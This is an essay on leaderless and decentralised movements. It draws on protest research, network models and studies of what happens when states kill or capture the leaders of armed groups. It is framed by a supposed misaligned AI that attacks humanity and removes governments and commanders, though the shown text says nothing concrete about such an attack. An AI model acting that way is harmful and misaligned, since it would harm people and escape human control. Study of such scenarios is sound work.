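# Survivability and strategic capacity in leaderless movements, and whether surviving humans could act together against an AI

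## What "leaderless" means and why the question arises

A leaderless movement is one in which no person or body is publicly recognised as able to decide or speak for the whole. It usually still has influential organisers. In *Twitter and Tear Gas*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci (2017) traces the wish to do without formal leaders back at least to the protest movements of the 1960s. Phones and social media later made that wish far easier to act on. The best-known examples are fairly recent. The Arab uprisings began in Tunisia in December 2010 and spread across North Africa and the Middle East in 2011. Occupy Wall Street began in Zuccotti Park, New York, in September 2011. The Hong Kong protests ran from June 2019 into 2020.

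People often make two claims about leaderless movements. The first is that the authorities cannot stop such a movement by removing its leaders, because it has none. In August 2019, after police in Hong Kong had arrested several well-known activists, the lawyer Wilson Leung told the American radio programme The World (2019) that the arrests would probably achieve little, because the protests did not depend on prominent figures or well-known organisations. The second claim is that a movement without leaders cannot direct its own course. During the same protests, Bernard Chan, an adviser to the Hong Kong government, looked for somebody who could make a deal, but found nobody who could promise that others would also go home. "Who am I negotiating with?" Chan asked in the Macau Daily Times' *In leaderless movement, officials don't know who to negotiate with*.

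Tufekci argues that the lack of defined leaders both protects a movement from decapitation (the killing or capture of leaders to weaken or end an organisation) and co-optation (buying off or absorbing them), and leaves it unable to negotiate with its opponents or even within its own ranks. Elsewhere in the book, she says that leaderless movements are "less prone" to decapitation and that leaderlessness "greatly limits" their capacity to negotiate. This milder version is easier to defend because it treats both effects as matters of degree, and evidence can raise or lower the estimate of each.

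The same two claims bear on a question about artificial intelligence. Suppose a misaligned AI, meaning one whose aims conflict with what its makers intended, attacked humanity and removed governments and military commanders but left many people alive. Would the survivors be an actor, able to agree on a response and carry it out together, or only a crowd?

### Leaderless, networked, decentralised

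"Leaderless", "networked" and "decentralised" mean different things, though writing about protest tends to blur them. "Leaderless" concerns who may decide or speak. "Networked" concerns how people reach one another. Members of a networked movement find each other and coordinate mainly through many-to-many links, often online, rather than through a formal organisation. "Decentralised" concerns where decisions are made. The parts of a decentralised organisation can decide and act without orders from a centre, though the organisation may have local leaders and formal rules.

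A union federation is decentralised but led. The member unions of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation, bargain and call strikes for themselves, but the federation has a president. A hashtag protest is networked, but a handful of accounts may still dominate it. At Gezi Park in Istanbul in 2013, according to a survey that Tufekci reports, 69 per cent of the protesters in the park had first heard of the protests through social media, and only about 21 per cent had ties to a party or a non-governmental organisation. Yet in networked protests generally, Tufekci observed, a few people with large followings keep emerging as informal spokespersons. Other groups have no leader but are barely decentralised. Some British climate groups described in *On the Virtues of Information Security in the UK Climate Movement* (2025) reject formal leadership and decide by consensus, amending a proposal until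 everyone can accept it. No part of such a group can act alone on a matter that goes to consensus.

Real movements mix these forms. In June 2012 the leaders of CONFECH, the confederation of Chilean student unions, called a march for the 28th and promoted it with a first-person hashtag, #YoMarchoEl28 ("I march on the 28th"). *The Role of Organizations in Networked Mobilization* (2025) found that the hashtag reached its first thousand retweets in eight days, while another of the movement's hashtags took 57. More than 100,000 people marched in Santiago. Individuals spread the message to one another, but the officers of a formal organisation had chosen the date.

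Engineers use "decentralised" in a narrower sense. *On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964), a RAND Corporation study of how a communications network might survive an enemy attack, compared three layouts. In a centralised network, every station connects through one hub. A decentralised network has several hubs, which connect through a larger one, so an attacker can still cut off most stations by destroying a few hubs. A distributed network is a mesh in which each station has links to several neighbours, and it is the only one of the three that gives an attacker no small set of targets. An organisation with strong regional chiefs resembles the decentralised network more than the distributed one, however freely the chiefs may act.

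The rival claims concern survivability and strategic capacity. Survivability is the ability to keep existing and acting after losing leaders, members or communications. *Why David Sometimes Wins* (Ganz, 2009) briefly defines strategic capacity as "the ability to devise good strategy". Here it means the ability to choose aims, match means to them, revise both as things change, and get members to go along with them.

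A movement can be survivable without having strategic capacity. Baran measured survivability as the share of stations that both escaped destruction and stayed in contact with the largest surviving group, and counted smaller, isolated groups as useless. He wanted to capture whether the stations could still "operate together as a coherent entity". The test is sensible for switching equipment, since a station that has power and a connection will forward whatever arrives. A movement could pass the same test if all its members could reach one another, but they would still have to agree on what to do.

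### Freeman's argument about informal elites

Both opening claims rest on the assumption that some movements really have no leaders. Jo Freeman, an American feminist writer and organiser, denied this. Her 1972 essay appeared in the magazine *The Second Wave* under the name "Joreen" and, as she later put it, "spread all over the world", mostly in unauthorised copies and translations. It was about the women's liberation movement, whose members had adopted small, informal discussion groups and come to treat the lack of structure as a principle.

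Freeman (1972) argues in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* that any group that meets for long enough will settle into some pattern of who does what and who listens to whom, because people differ in talent, temperament and background. Members can choose whether to have a formal structure, but an informal one will form in any case.

If a group sets up no regular channels of communication, news and opinions travel through existing friendships. Friends talk between meetings and consult each other before decisions. In meetings, they interrupt each other less and give way to each other more easily. They become what Freeman calls an elite, a small group with power over a larger group of which it is part, usually without direct responsibility to the larger group and often without its knowledge or consent. They don't need to conspire for this to happen, and their friendship and political activity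 would probably each continue without the other.

People then enter the circle through friendship, which has little to do with competence. Freeman reports that in the movement's early years it helped to be married, and in many cities to be married to a New Left man, because these men had the mailing lists and printing presses. Women with full-time jobs were often shut out because they lacked time for all the meetings and socialising, so on this view formal procedure helps busy people.

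Freeman objects to informal elites because nobody can hold them to account. She does not call them wicked, and she grants that they can do useful work and that some behave responsibly to keep their influence. But members never gave them their power, so members have no procedure for taking it back. Calling the group structureless makes this worse, because the group cannot set limits on power it does not officially recognize.

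A related difficulty is that journalists want to know what a movement thinks, and if it appoints no spokesperson, they go to whichever members have caught the public eye. Freeman calls these women "stars". The movement cannot dismiss them, but other members resent and attack them, which either drives them out or leaves them feeling that they owe the movement nothing. Some forty years later Wael Ghonim, whose Facebook page had been an organising hub for the Egyptian uprising, stayed off social media for two years, mainly because of attacks from inside the movement. He told Tufekci, half in jest, that standing up to the mainstream on Twitter was harder than standing up to a dictator. Similarly, an article on African protest for the Council on Foreign Relations reports that hardly any of the entertainers and other celebrities who had recently become prominent as activists belonged to a known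 political, student or labour organisation. The author concludes that one generation of leaders is giving way to another, and that "leaderless" is the wrong word.

Freeman also says when an unstructured group can get things done. Its task must be narrow and specific, such as putting on a conference. Its members must be few, alike and in constant touch, and several of them must be able to do each job, so that no one is indispensable. These conditions limit the group to about five people, or to ten or fifteen if it consists of smaller teams with overlapping members. A whole movement cannot meet them. Unstructured groups could therefore join a national campaign that a structured body such as the National Organization for Women had designed, but they could not run one of their own and had no way to decide their own priorities.

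All this rests on one participant's knowledge of one movement, without counts or comparison groups, but later studies of different kinds of protesters support parts of it. *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* (2026) looked at Ugandans who campaign against the East African Crude Oil Pipeline. Membership was loose and people chose whether to join each action, yet a core of four to seven protesters led the planning of each protest. Jobs such as media or legal liaison rotated between protests. When some organisers were arrested, people from another movement planned the next action. Freeman had listed interchangeable members as a condition for finishing a task. In Uganda, interchangeability also kept protests going under repression, which suggests that a small informal core need not be fragile if others can do its work.

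The evidence on accountability is thinner. In October 2026, Italian students who had organised through Telegram chats fell out with Italia in Piazza, the group that ran the chats. A breakaway chat opened with messages accusing Italia in Piazza of tolerating racism and fascism and of shutting participants out of collective decisions. Two days later, with the original chats no longer accessible, a second successor appeared, and three of the six accounts that had run the old group became its administrators. *Rapid Mobilisation and Organisational Fragmentation* (2026) found only 185 accounts active in both successors, about 7 per cent of the users observed in each. The accusation is one side's version, and a quarrel over racism and fascism might have split even a group with excellent procedures. Still, participants who could not remove the organisers left them, as one would expect from Freeman's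 argument.

Freeman proposed that a group assign particular tasks to particular people by democratic procedure, make them answer to those who chose them, and spread and rotate authority rather than give it to a single strong leader. It should match work to ability and interest, and share information and resources widely. Cathy Levine replied with *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974), published in the anarchist journal *Black Rose*. She granted Freeman's good faith but called the essay destructive, arguing that it distorted and maligned a way of organising that women had adopted deliberately. This objection does not refute Freeman's account of how inner circles form, since a group can choose informality on purpose and still acquire one. It does raise the question of what informality might be for. One possible answer, which Freeman says little about, is protection from a hostile state.

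### Unled, or without a leader the state can claim

In September 2026, the Journal of Democracy published *What "Leaderless" Actually Means* by Kinuthia Ndung'u and Wanjira Wanjiru, two Kenyan organisers who had taken part in the protests that forced Kenya's president to withdraw a tax bill in 2024. They dispute the usual description of the uprising, writing that it was "not unled" and that its organisers had deliberately arranged it "without a single claimable public leader". In such a movement, people do the work of leadership, but the state cannot single out any of them as the movement's head to buy off, threaten or present as the voice of one ethnic group. The organisers called the movement leaderless, tribeless and partyless to try to stop the government from co-opting it, mobilising people along ethnic lines or making private deals with a few leaders.

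The essay identifies several forms of leadership in the movement. Trusted organisers ran the mobile-money accounts that paid for bail and hospital bills. Participants debated strategy in live audio rooms on X and planned routes and logistics in chat groups. When the state spread false protest routes online, the movement came to rely on organisers who had earned their credibility over years. The writers are describing their own work, so they have some interest in presenting it as well organised. But *Solidarity and Implications of a Leaderless Movement in Hong Kong* similarly finds that Hong Kong's 2019 movement had many decentralised platforms for making decisions, some involving well-known movement leaders and others anonymous activists.

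Freeman and the Kenyan organisers thus agree that somebody leads, but they worry about different onlookers. Freeman wants the members to know who holds power, and remarks that the cleverest elites avoid becoming well known because fame would expose them. Ndung'u and Wanjiru want the state not to know, or at least to have no one it can treat as the head. Both are possible in a group of a dozen, since anyone who pays attention at a small meeting can see who influences whom. The two aims conflict among hundreds of thousands of strangers on open platforms, because the police can read whatever the members can. Organisers partly resolved this by accounting publicly for every shilling in the mobile-money accounts, which let donors check the spending without anybody holding an office. But public accounts do not let members overrule or replace an organiser.

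The distinction changes both of the opening claims. If a movement has leaders but doesn't claim them, its protection against decapitation depends on how well it hides or replaces them, and its trouble with steering may lie less in making plans than in binding everyone to them. People may follow a route or slogan that an unclaimed leader suggests, but that leader cannot sign an agreement on the movement's behalf. Unclaimed leaders can also still be targeted. Ndung'u and Wanjiru report that the Kenyan state abducted prominent organisers, so it evidently could find people it thought worth removing, even in a movement without formal leaders.

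## Survivability: what helps an organisation outlive its leaders

A movement that loses its organisers may survive in some ways but not others. Its members may still be free and committed. The organisation may still exist, with its channels, funds, roles and name. The cause may still have supporters who never joined anything. Those who remain may or may not still be able to plan something and carry it out together.

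Some of these four can survive when others do not. When the Italian students' Telegram group broke up in October 2026, the members and the cause remained, but the members no longer had a common organisation. Researchers who count survivals therefore have to choose which of the four to count. In *Targeting Top Terrorists*, Bryan Price (2012) treated an armed group as dead once two years had passed without a violent attack, whether its members had all gone home or were all in prison. Price also counted a group that had merged into an umbrella organisation as alive for as long as the umbrella organisation lasted. Both rules are reasonable, but different rules could have produced different death rates.

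### The starfish and leaderless resistance

Ori Brafman and Rod Beckstrom made the popular case for decentralisation in a business book, *The Starfish and the Spider* (2006). The title contrasts a spider, which dies if its head is cut off, with a starfish, which has no head and regrows lost arms; in some species a severed arm can grow into a new starfish. Their main historical example is the Apache, whose leaders, the nant'ans, led by example and could not compel anyone. When the Spanish killed one nant'an, people followed another. Brafman and Beckstrom also describe how, after American courts shut down Napster, a music-sharing service that relied on central servers, users moved to increasingly decentralised services. They conclude that attacking a decentralised organisation tends to make it even more decentralised.

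The book is less one-sided than its title. The Apache story ends in defeat, after the American authorities gave the nant'ans cattle. Nant'ans who could hand out or withhold cattle had real power, so people began to compete for the position, and the society became more hierarchical and easier to control. Brafman and Beckstrom also think that most starfish organisations need a "catalyst", someone who brings people together and then steps back. Their evidence is limited because they chose cases to illustrate a thesis, and because leaderless groups that fell apart within a month left little for them to find.

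Louis Beam, a former Ku Klux Klan leader in Texas, had proposed a harsher version of the idea two decades earlier. He wanted the white-supremacist movement to survive informers and prosecutions, and explained how it could in an essay called *Leaderless Resistance*, published in 1983 and again in 1992. In a hierarchy, one informer near the top can expose everybody below. Beam proposed that individuals and very small groups with a shared outlook should instead act without taking orders from anyone or reporting to anyone. He credited the idea to Ulius Amoss, a former intelligence officer who was thinking in the early 1960s about how Americans might resist a communist takeover.

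In a roundtable that Stephen Tankel introduced in *No Silver Bullets*, terrorism researcher Colin Clarke accepts that killing leaders is not a viable tactic against a leaderless movement. This is close to true by definition, since there are no leaders to kill. But leaderless resistance protects the members and the cause by giving up the organisation in advance. Cells that never communicate can't pool money, agree on a date or restrain one another.

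In *Organizational Structure and the Effects of Targeting Terrorist Leadership*, Rowlands and Kilberg (2011) summarise a more careful, scholarly version of the same argument: networked groups are designed to work without central leadership, so losing any one leader should matter little. They add that hierarchies may also be resilient because they have procedures for promoting and replacing people, a point Brafman and Beckstrom mostly pass over.

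### Ten people in a star and in a ring

The structural part of the argument can be checked on a small example of ten people. In a star, one person, the hub, is linked to each of the other nine, who have no links among themselves, so there are nine links. In a ring, each person is linked to two neighbours, so there are ten.

If the police arrest the hub of the star, the other nine people are isolated, but if they arrest anyone in the ring, the other nine stay connected in a chain. On a measure like Baran's, the share of the original members who end up in the largest surviving group, the star scores one in ten and the ring nine in ten, although the ring has only one more link.

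The ring's disadvantage is that messages travel more slowly. A message in the star needs at most two steps, from one member to the hub and from the hub to another member, while in the ring it may need five. The average over all pairs is 1.8 steps in the star and about 2.8 in the ring. Each step takes time and gives somebody a chance to garble or stop the message. One arrest slows the ring further by turning it into a chain of nine, where a message from one end to the other needs eight steps. A second arrest, of the person in the middle, leaves two groups of four that cannot reach each other.

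The star's weakness depends almost entirely on the attacker knowing whom to remove. A random arrest has a one in ten chance of removing the hub, which isolates everyone else. The other nine times, the remaining nine members stay connected. On average, the largest group left after one random arrest has 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 people, compared with nine in the ring.

Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási showed in *Nature* in 2000 that the same contrast holds in large networks. They compared networks in which everyone has roughly the same number of links with "scale-free" networks, such as the internet and the World Wide Web, in which most members have few links and a handful have very many. They deleted members either at random or starting with the best-connected, and measured how far apart the remaining members were. Deleting 5 per cent of a scale-free network at random hardly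 changed the distances. Deleting the best-connected 5 per cent doubled the typical distance, and deleting more of the best-connected members broke the network into fragments. In the more equal networks, it made little difference which members they deleted.

A movement can therefore have no leaders and still have hubs. Freeman's informal elites are hubs, and so are the few accounts with large followings that Tufekci saw emerge in networked protests. Such a movement will survive mass arrests of ordinary marchers, which may persuade its members and opponents that it has no weak point. It could still collapse if the police targeted the dozen people through whom most messages passed. On an open platform, the police can identify many of them from their follower counts.

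However, the model doesn't let the remaining members form new links after losing others. People do form new links, as the Ugandan pipeline protesters did when others stepped in for arrested organisers. The damage from losing a member depends on how many links the loss cuts and on how quickly the survivors can find one another again and agree on who does the missing person's work. Most of the evidence on this recovery comes from armed groups, because states have killed or captured these groups' leaders often enough for researchers to count the results.

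### What happens to armed groups that lose a leader

The political scientist Jenna Jordan carried out the first large study, *When Heads Roll* (2009), which covered 298 incidents between 1945 and 2004 in which a state killed or arrested a leader of a terrorist group. Jordan counted a removal as a success if the group was then inactive for two years. Among groups that had lost leaders, 53 per cent were no longer active, compared with 70 per cent of groups that had never lost one. Jordan concluded that removing leaders did not work and could even prolong a group's life. Young groups and small ones were the most likely to collapse, while groups with more than 500 members rarely did.

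The comparison between 53 and 70 per cent is weaker than it looks, because a group has to last long enough to lose a leader. A group that forms, carries out a few attacks and dissolves within a year will usually be counted among those that never lost one. It raises their death rate but provides little evidence about leadership.

Price avoided this problem by comparing groups of the same age. The study covers 207 terrorist groups active between 1970 and 2008 and 204 occasions on which a state killed or captured a group's top leader. It uses a Cox model, which estimates how losing a leader changes a group's risk of ending at each moment, given that the group has lasted that long. Groups that had lost a leader ended at 3.6 to 6.7 times the rate of groups that had not. The range reflects different assumptions about how long the effect lasts, from one year to the rest of the group's life.

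The effect also shrinks as a group gets older. Price estimates that losing a leader multiplies a group's risk of ending by exp(2.17 − 0.073*t*), where *t* is the group's age in years. The multiplier is about 8.8 for a group in its first year, 4.2 at ten years and 2.0 at twenty. Price writes that there may be no effect by about twenty years, presumably because few groups last that long and the estimate becomes very uncertain.

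Another difficulty is that a state may catch a leader when it is already winning, so the successes that led to the capture may also be what finishes off the group. Patrick Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) addresses this by comparing successful and failed attempts to kill or capture the top leaders of insurgencies. It covers 118 attempts, 46 of them successful, drawn from 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003. Governments decide whether to make an attempt based on how the war is going, but luck plays a large part in whether it succeeds. The Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev, for example, escaped one alleged plot because a late change of plan put him in a different car. The failures can therefore serve as a control group for the successes. The two sets were similar in regime type, national wealth, terrain and distance from the capital, though the countries where attempts succeeded tended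 to have larger populations.

Campaigns were about 27 percentage points more likely to end in a year when the government removed the leader than in a year when it tried and failed. The government was also about 32 points more likely to win. In most of Johnston's models, insurgents carried out fewer attacks and the fighting killed fewer people. These differences are large, given that a campaign in the sample had only about a 9 per cent chance of ending in any one year.

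### Why the studies disagree

Price thinks the main problem with Jordan's work is that its two-year test is too strict. A treatment that takes five years to kill a disease would fail it. Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, reviewed both rivals and replied that if a group ends ten years after losing its leader, something else probably ended it. Jordan also calculated from Price's article that about 30 per cent of groups ended within two years of losing their leader. By the end of the study in 2008, 70 per cent had ended.

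The time window cannot be the whole explanation, though. Johnston looked only at the year of the attempt, a shorter window than Jordan's, and still found a large effect. Price also found a large effect when the model limited the impact of losing a leader to a single year.

Some of the disagreement is about what it means for removing a leader to work. Price's groups lived for an estimated 16 years on average, so if their risk had been constant, roughly 12 per cent would have ended in any two years. In fact 30 per cent ended within two years of losing their leader, which is a big increase but still leaves seven in ten that survived. The increase matters to a government deciding whether to remove a leader, but the survival rate is more relevant to whether organisations can outlive their leaders, and on that question the three researchers are closer than their titles suggest. Even in Johnston's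 sample, most campaigns continued past the year in which they lost their leader.

The results also depend on which leaders a study counts. Price and Johnston counted only the top leader or leaders. Jordan objected that this could bias the results towards success, especially for insurgencies, which may depend heavily on a single leader. Her later book, *Leadership Decapitation* (2019), supports this objection with data showing that removing the top leader is more likely to stop a group's activity than removing members of the tier below.

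Jordan argued that Johnston should also have looked at groups whose leaders nobody had attacked, since a failed attempt may itself change things, for instance by killing bystanders and driving recruits to the insurgents. Johnston had partly anticipated this objection with a second analysis, which compared years with an attempt to similar years without one. Successful attempts still raised the chance that the campaign would end by about 28 percentage points, while failed ones had an effect close to zero. Matching can account only for factors that researchers can measure, but these results make it unlikely that a backlash against failed attempts produced the main result.

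The samples also differ. Johnston studied guerrilla wars, including those of groups that did not attack civilians, while Jordan and Price studied terrorist groups. Johnston found that losing a leader may hurt older insurgencies more. Jordan disagrees, and suspects that Johnston got this result by putting every campaign over ten years old into a single category.

Single cases can be just as hard to settle. In 1992 the Peruvian police captured Abimael Guzmán, the founder of the Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency. Johnston writes that the capture crippled the group's bid for power. Jordan's book argues that the Shining Path withstood it because the group still had an organised hierarchy and plenty of local support, and that it became fragile only later in the decade as it lost both. Both may be right, since the organisation survived Guzmán's arrest but may have lost its chance of taking over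 Peru.

### Bureaucracy and local support

Jordan gives three reasons why some groups survive the loss of a leader, and they differ greatly from the starfish model. A group with a bureaucracy has rules, a chain of command and staff who know their jobs, so it can appoint a successor and carry on. A group with support in the surrounding community can replace its people and money. A group whose beliefs come from that community does not need a particular leader to explain them.

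The book tests this on a much larger dataset than the first article. Tankel describes over 1,000 instances of targeting against 180 groups, while Larry Miller (2023), in a review also titled *Leadership Decapitation*, gives 1,276 instances between 1970 and 2016. Large groups and religious or separatist ones were the hardest to stop. But Price found that size made no difference, and that religious groups, though long-lived, were almost five times as likely as nationalist ones to end after losing a leader. The statistics therefore don't show which kinds of group are most likely to survive losing a leader. The evidence that bureaucracy helps comes more from the histories of particular groups.

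Hamas is Jordan's clearest case. Its leadership had survived 81 targeting incidents by the time of the book, which covers Israeli operations from 1988 to 2014. Hamas ran schools and social services that earned it local support, and it combined a formal hierarchy at the top with local networks below. On 6 December 2026 Israel killed Nafez Sbeih, who had led Hamas's armed wing since May. He was the fifth holder of the post to die since the Gaza war began, according to Al-Monitor's *Israel kills Hamas military chief in Gaza* (2026). A Hamas spokesperson confirmed his death, and residents and medics said the strike killed six people, two of them children, according to Reuters's *Israeli military kills chief of Hamas' armed wing in Gaza strike* (2026).

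Sbeih's career, as Israel describes it, looks like that of an ordinary senior officer. Xinhua's *Israel says it killed Hamas military chief in Gaza* (2026) reports that he had run military intelligence and served as deputy commander of the Gaza City Brigade before his promotion. Hamas evidently had a supply of such people. It had also kept his appointment secret, as the Israeli broadcaster Kan reported, but Israel found him through intelligence work. The Kenyan organisers had avoided having a leader whom the state could claim. Hamas kept the post but hid who held it, and in this case the secrecy protected Sbeih for about seven months.

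Michael Milshtein (2026) wrote in *Another Heir Eliminated, but Hamas Is Not Collapsing Soon* that the killings showed how deeply Israeli intelligence had penetrated Gaza, but had not so far undermined Hamas's structure, functioning or hold on the territory. This is one analyst's judgement, made within hours of the strike. Israel accused Sbeih of trying to rebuild Hamas's military capabilities, which implies that the war had destroyed a good part of them. The organisation had outlived five commanders, but it was less able to act than in 2023. States can also outlive their leaders. Majid Yeganeh (2026) notes in *Why Decapitation Doesn't Necessarily Defeat a Regime* that the Iranian political system did not collapse after American and Israeli strikes killed its supreme leader in February 2026.

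Al-Qaeda fits the starfish better, but only in part. States targeted the group and its affiliates 288 times between 1995 and 2016. After American forces killed Osama bin Laden, Jordan (2014) judged in *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* that his death was unlikely to cause a significant decline in the group. The affiliates in North Africa, Yemen and elsewhere ran their own affairs, so attacks on the central leadership did not stop them. But each affiliate had a working bureaucracy of its own. Clarke adds that documents from bin Laden's house show he was a hands-on leader to the end, and that his successor, Ayman al-Zawahiri, struggled to inspire the same allegiance. The branch in Iraq later broke away and became the Islamic State. Nobody knows whether bin Laden could have prevented the split, but al-Qaeda's affiliates found it easier to survive his death than to keep a common direction.

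The Iraqi branch also shows how a group can learn from a loss. American forces killed its founder, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a controversial foreigner, in 2006. According to Craig Whiteside, another contributor to Tankel's roundtable, the group replaced him with a little-known Iraqi bureaucrat and set out the qualifications for a leader, so that authority would attach to the position rather than the person. After its leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi died in 2019, the Islamic State did not publish his successor's real name, yet none of its outlying provinces renounced their allegiance.

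Unlike the ring, rules of this kind keep the speed of the star while removing most of its fragility. If the ten people in the star agree on a deputy, who has a link to the hub and to each of the other eight, the group needs seventeen links instead of nine. If the police then arrest the hub, the remaining nine form a new star around the deputy, and a message still takes at most two steps. An attacker who removes the hub and the deputy together still leaves the other eight with no links. A bureaucracy does something similar with a longer list of deputies.

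The roundtable also contains two criticisms of Jordan's evidence. Whiteside shows that the attack counts for Iraq are badly wrong. Jordan's source recorded five attacks by the Iraqi branch in 2006, but the group issued 1,104 media statements that year, and over 90 per cent of them claimed at least one attack. Whiteside thinks better data would have strengthened Jordan's case. Megan Stewart's criticism is more troubling for the theory. She points out that most of the incidents in the dataset hit just nine groups. Groups under constant attack have strong reasons to guard their leaders and plan successions, so their resilience may be a result of the targeting as much as a cause of their survival. *Jema'ah Islamiyah*, a 2026 dissertation at Virginia Tech, gives another reason for caution. It traces how an Indonesian terrorist network changed and declined under targeting between 2000 and 2010,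 and concludes that no single theory explains everything that happened.

Rowlands and Kilberg tested the starfish argument directly. They sorted armed groups into four types: "market" groups with no formal leadership, such as the Earth Liberation Front; flat networks; hub-and-spoke groups; and full bureaucracies, such as the Palestine Liberation Organization. Of the 249 groups in their sample, 170 ended between 1970 and 2007. A group had about a 4.5 per cent chance of ending in any one year, and the chance was nearly five percentage points higher for the two decentralised types than for the two centralised ones. Other things being equal, market groups carried out 64 per cent as many attacks as the centralised groups.

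Decentralised groups ended sooner in general. That does not quite refute the starfish argument, which is about what happens after an attack on the leadership. The study found no clear link between a group's structure and whether it ended after such an attack, but it had too few cases to tell. One apparently significant result, for flat networks that lost a senior commander, depended on a single Colombian paramilitary group.

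The figures for attacks are more suggestive. Hub-and-spoke groups carried out far fewer attacks in the year after they lost a leader, almost 90 per cent fewer in some estimates. Bureaucracies showed no significant change after a leader's capture. When a state killed a leader of a flat network, attacks in the following year rose to 2.8 times the expected level, perhaps in reprisal. The estimates for each type rest on few events, and some results are odd, but the hub-and-spoke groups did behave as expected of a star network.

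Price also tested whether a group's structure mattered and found no effect, but used a measure that Price admits is weak, namely whether the group had one leader or several. Johnston suspects that decentralisation does harm, because scattered cells find it hard and dangerous to communicate and so cannot mount large operations. Jordan replies that a group that scatters because it has lost its leader differs from one that had already learned to work in separate parts. That seems right, and it means that a movement cannot count on decentralising successfully in an emergency.

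### Factions in protest movements

Protest movements may depend on their leaders less than armed groups do. Price argues that losing a leader should be especially damaging to a terrorist group because the group is violent and secret, and its members join for its values rather than for pay. An open, peaceful movement has only the last of these traits. Its members can meet in public to choose a replacement, and they do not depend on one person for information. But it may have no rules of succession, and a state can arrest its members by the hundred.

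Hannah Chesterton's doctoral thesis, *Crackdowns and coalitions* (American University, 2023), examines how such movements survive repression of all kinds, not only the loss of leaders. One part compares "maximalist" movements, which aim to bring down a government, expel an occupier or secede. Among these, movements with a lot of conflict between factions were more likely to survive than unified ones. A movement's risk of being suppressed did not change as it aged, whereas Price found that older armed groups were more likely to survive losing a leader.

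The finding is surprising because most organisers regard infighting as a weakness. Division may help a movement survive because each faction has its own leaders, members and money, so a state that destroys one has to start again with the next. But survival could also lead to division, since a movement that lasts longer has more time to quarrel. One that the state crushes in its first month may look united because it had no time to divide. Chesterton describes the relationship between structure and survival as complex and dependent on context.

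The thesis also examines the Maidan uprising of 2013–14 in Ukraine, where Chesterton argues that decentralised leadership and networks were vital to the movement's survival. Two further case studies concern American movements with more limited aims, both targeted by the FBI's covert counterintelligence programme. In these cases, the factions helped only if they cooperated. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but this condition fits what is known of the programme, in which FBI agents set rival groups and leaders against one another.

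## Strategic capacity: what it consists of and whether it needs leaders

Surviving repression gives a movement more time, but its members still have to decide how to use it. Marshall Ganz worked on the staff of the farm workers' union in California for sixteen years from 1965 and later taught organising at Harvard. He has tried to explain why some groups make much better decisions than others.

Ganz describes strategy as a way to "turn what we have into what we need to get what we want". In Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955, most bus passengers were black, and each of them had the fare. The fares normally bought individual rides, but when the passengers withheld them together, the bus company came to depend on the people it had mistreated. The passengers had no more resources than before, but someone had thought of a new use for what they had, and enough people had gone along.

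On this account, strategic capacity has three elements. The first is motivation. People who care intensely about a problem concentrate on it for longer, take more risks and keep trying after a failure, and they often commit to acting before they know how they will succeed. The second is access to relevant knowledge, including skill in particular tactics and current information about members, allies and opponents. A movement needs this information quickly because its own actions keep changing the situation. The third is a way of deliberating that lets a group learn. Its members must notice when a problem is new, look at it from several angles, try something and revise the plan based on what happens.

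Ganz traces these elements to who the leaders are and how they work together. A team does better if its members come from different backgrounds, know different people and have used different tactics. It should meet regularly, welcome dissent and have the authority to carry out what it decides. Its money should come from several groups of supporters whom it has to satisfy, since an organisation funded by outside grants can repeat the same mistake for as long as the grants continue. Its leaders should answer to the people they serve, or at least have volunteered, rather than be appointed by distant superiors.

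Ganz's theory also favours making decisions by negotiation followed by a vote, rather than by consensus or one person's command. In most groups, minorities drift towards the majority view and junior members defer to senior ones, so the range of ideas narrows over time. A vote lets the group act while the losing side goes on disagreeing, which preserves ideas the group may need later. This counts equally against movements that insist on consensus and those that rely on a commander.

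### The farm workers and their richer rival

California's growers had defeated every attempt since 1900 to build a lasting farm workers' union. They needed many workers at harvest and recruited poor immigrants with few political rights. When workers threatened to strike, the growers could usually bring in more. From the 1940s the bracero programme supplied growers with temporary workers from Mexico.

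In 1959 the AFL-CIO launched the Agricultural Workers Organizing Committee, or AWOC. Cabrillo College's *AWOC Organizing* describes its approach as top-down, with squads of pickets sent out to shut down farms at harvest while organisers negotiated with the growers. In July 1961 the AFL-CIO's president, George Meany, declared the attempt a failure and withdrew AWOC's charter and money. The federation later revived it, but the episode shows that AWOC's staff had to satisfy the AFL-CIO's leaders. In 1962 Cesar Chavez and a few colleagues founded a small association of mostly Mexican farm workers, with uncertain funds. It became the National Farm Workers Association and eventually the United Farm Workers (UFW).

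The bracero programme had ended by 1965, which gave both organisations an opportunity. AWOC acted first when its Filipino grape workers, led by Larry Itliong, began the strike in Delano that year, as Michigan Public's *In a town close to the farmworker movement, some struggle to process* (2026) recounts. Itliong had been organising farm workers for decades. About 800 people struck for a raise to $1.40 an hour, and a week later Chavez's association brought 2,000 Mexican workers into the strike.

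From then on the two organisations faced the same growers in the same season but made different choices. AWOC had called a strike much like earlier ones. Chavez's association turned the dispute into a civil rights struggle, with civil disobedience and help from churches and students, and called for a consumer boycott of Schenley Industries, a liquor company that owned 4,000 acres of grapes. Growers could replace striking field workers, but their power over immigrant labour did not help Schenley against a boycott in the cities.

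In March 1966 the strikers set out on a 300-mile march from Delano to Sacramento. They timed it for Lent and carried banners of Our Lady of Guadalupe. On 3 April, with the marchers still a week from Sacramento, Schenley's lawyer telephoned Chavez. The company did not want their arrival to become a national rally against it, and within days it had signed what Ganz calls the first real union contract in the history of Californian farm labour. The contract covered only about 300 workers, but within a year or so the association had also beaten the Teamsters, then the largest union in the country, in an election at the much larger DiGiorgio company, and had absorbed AWOC.

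Several familiar explanations cannot account for the difference. The civil rights movement and the end of the bracero programme helped everyone who was trying to organise farm workers. The losing side had more money. The consumer boycott was a clever idea, but the AFL-CIO and the Teamsters could have organised one too, and they had members in the cities and along the supply chain. Both sides had leaders, so having leaders cannot explain the difference either.

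*Resources and Resourcefulness* (Ganz, 2000) attributes the result to the three elements. Chavez's team was more committed. Its members knew farm workers, clergy, students and other unions, while their rivals knew mainly the union world. They also realised they needed a new way to organise, and worked it out by argument and trial. AWOC had at least one leader, Itliong, with deep local knowledge, so its weakness may have come partly from the distance between people like him and the officials who controlled the money.

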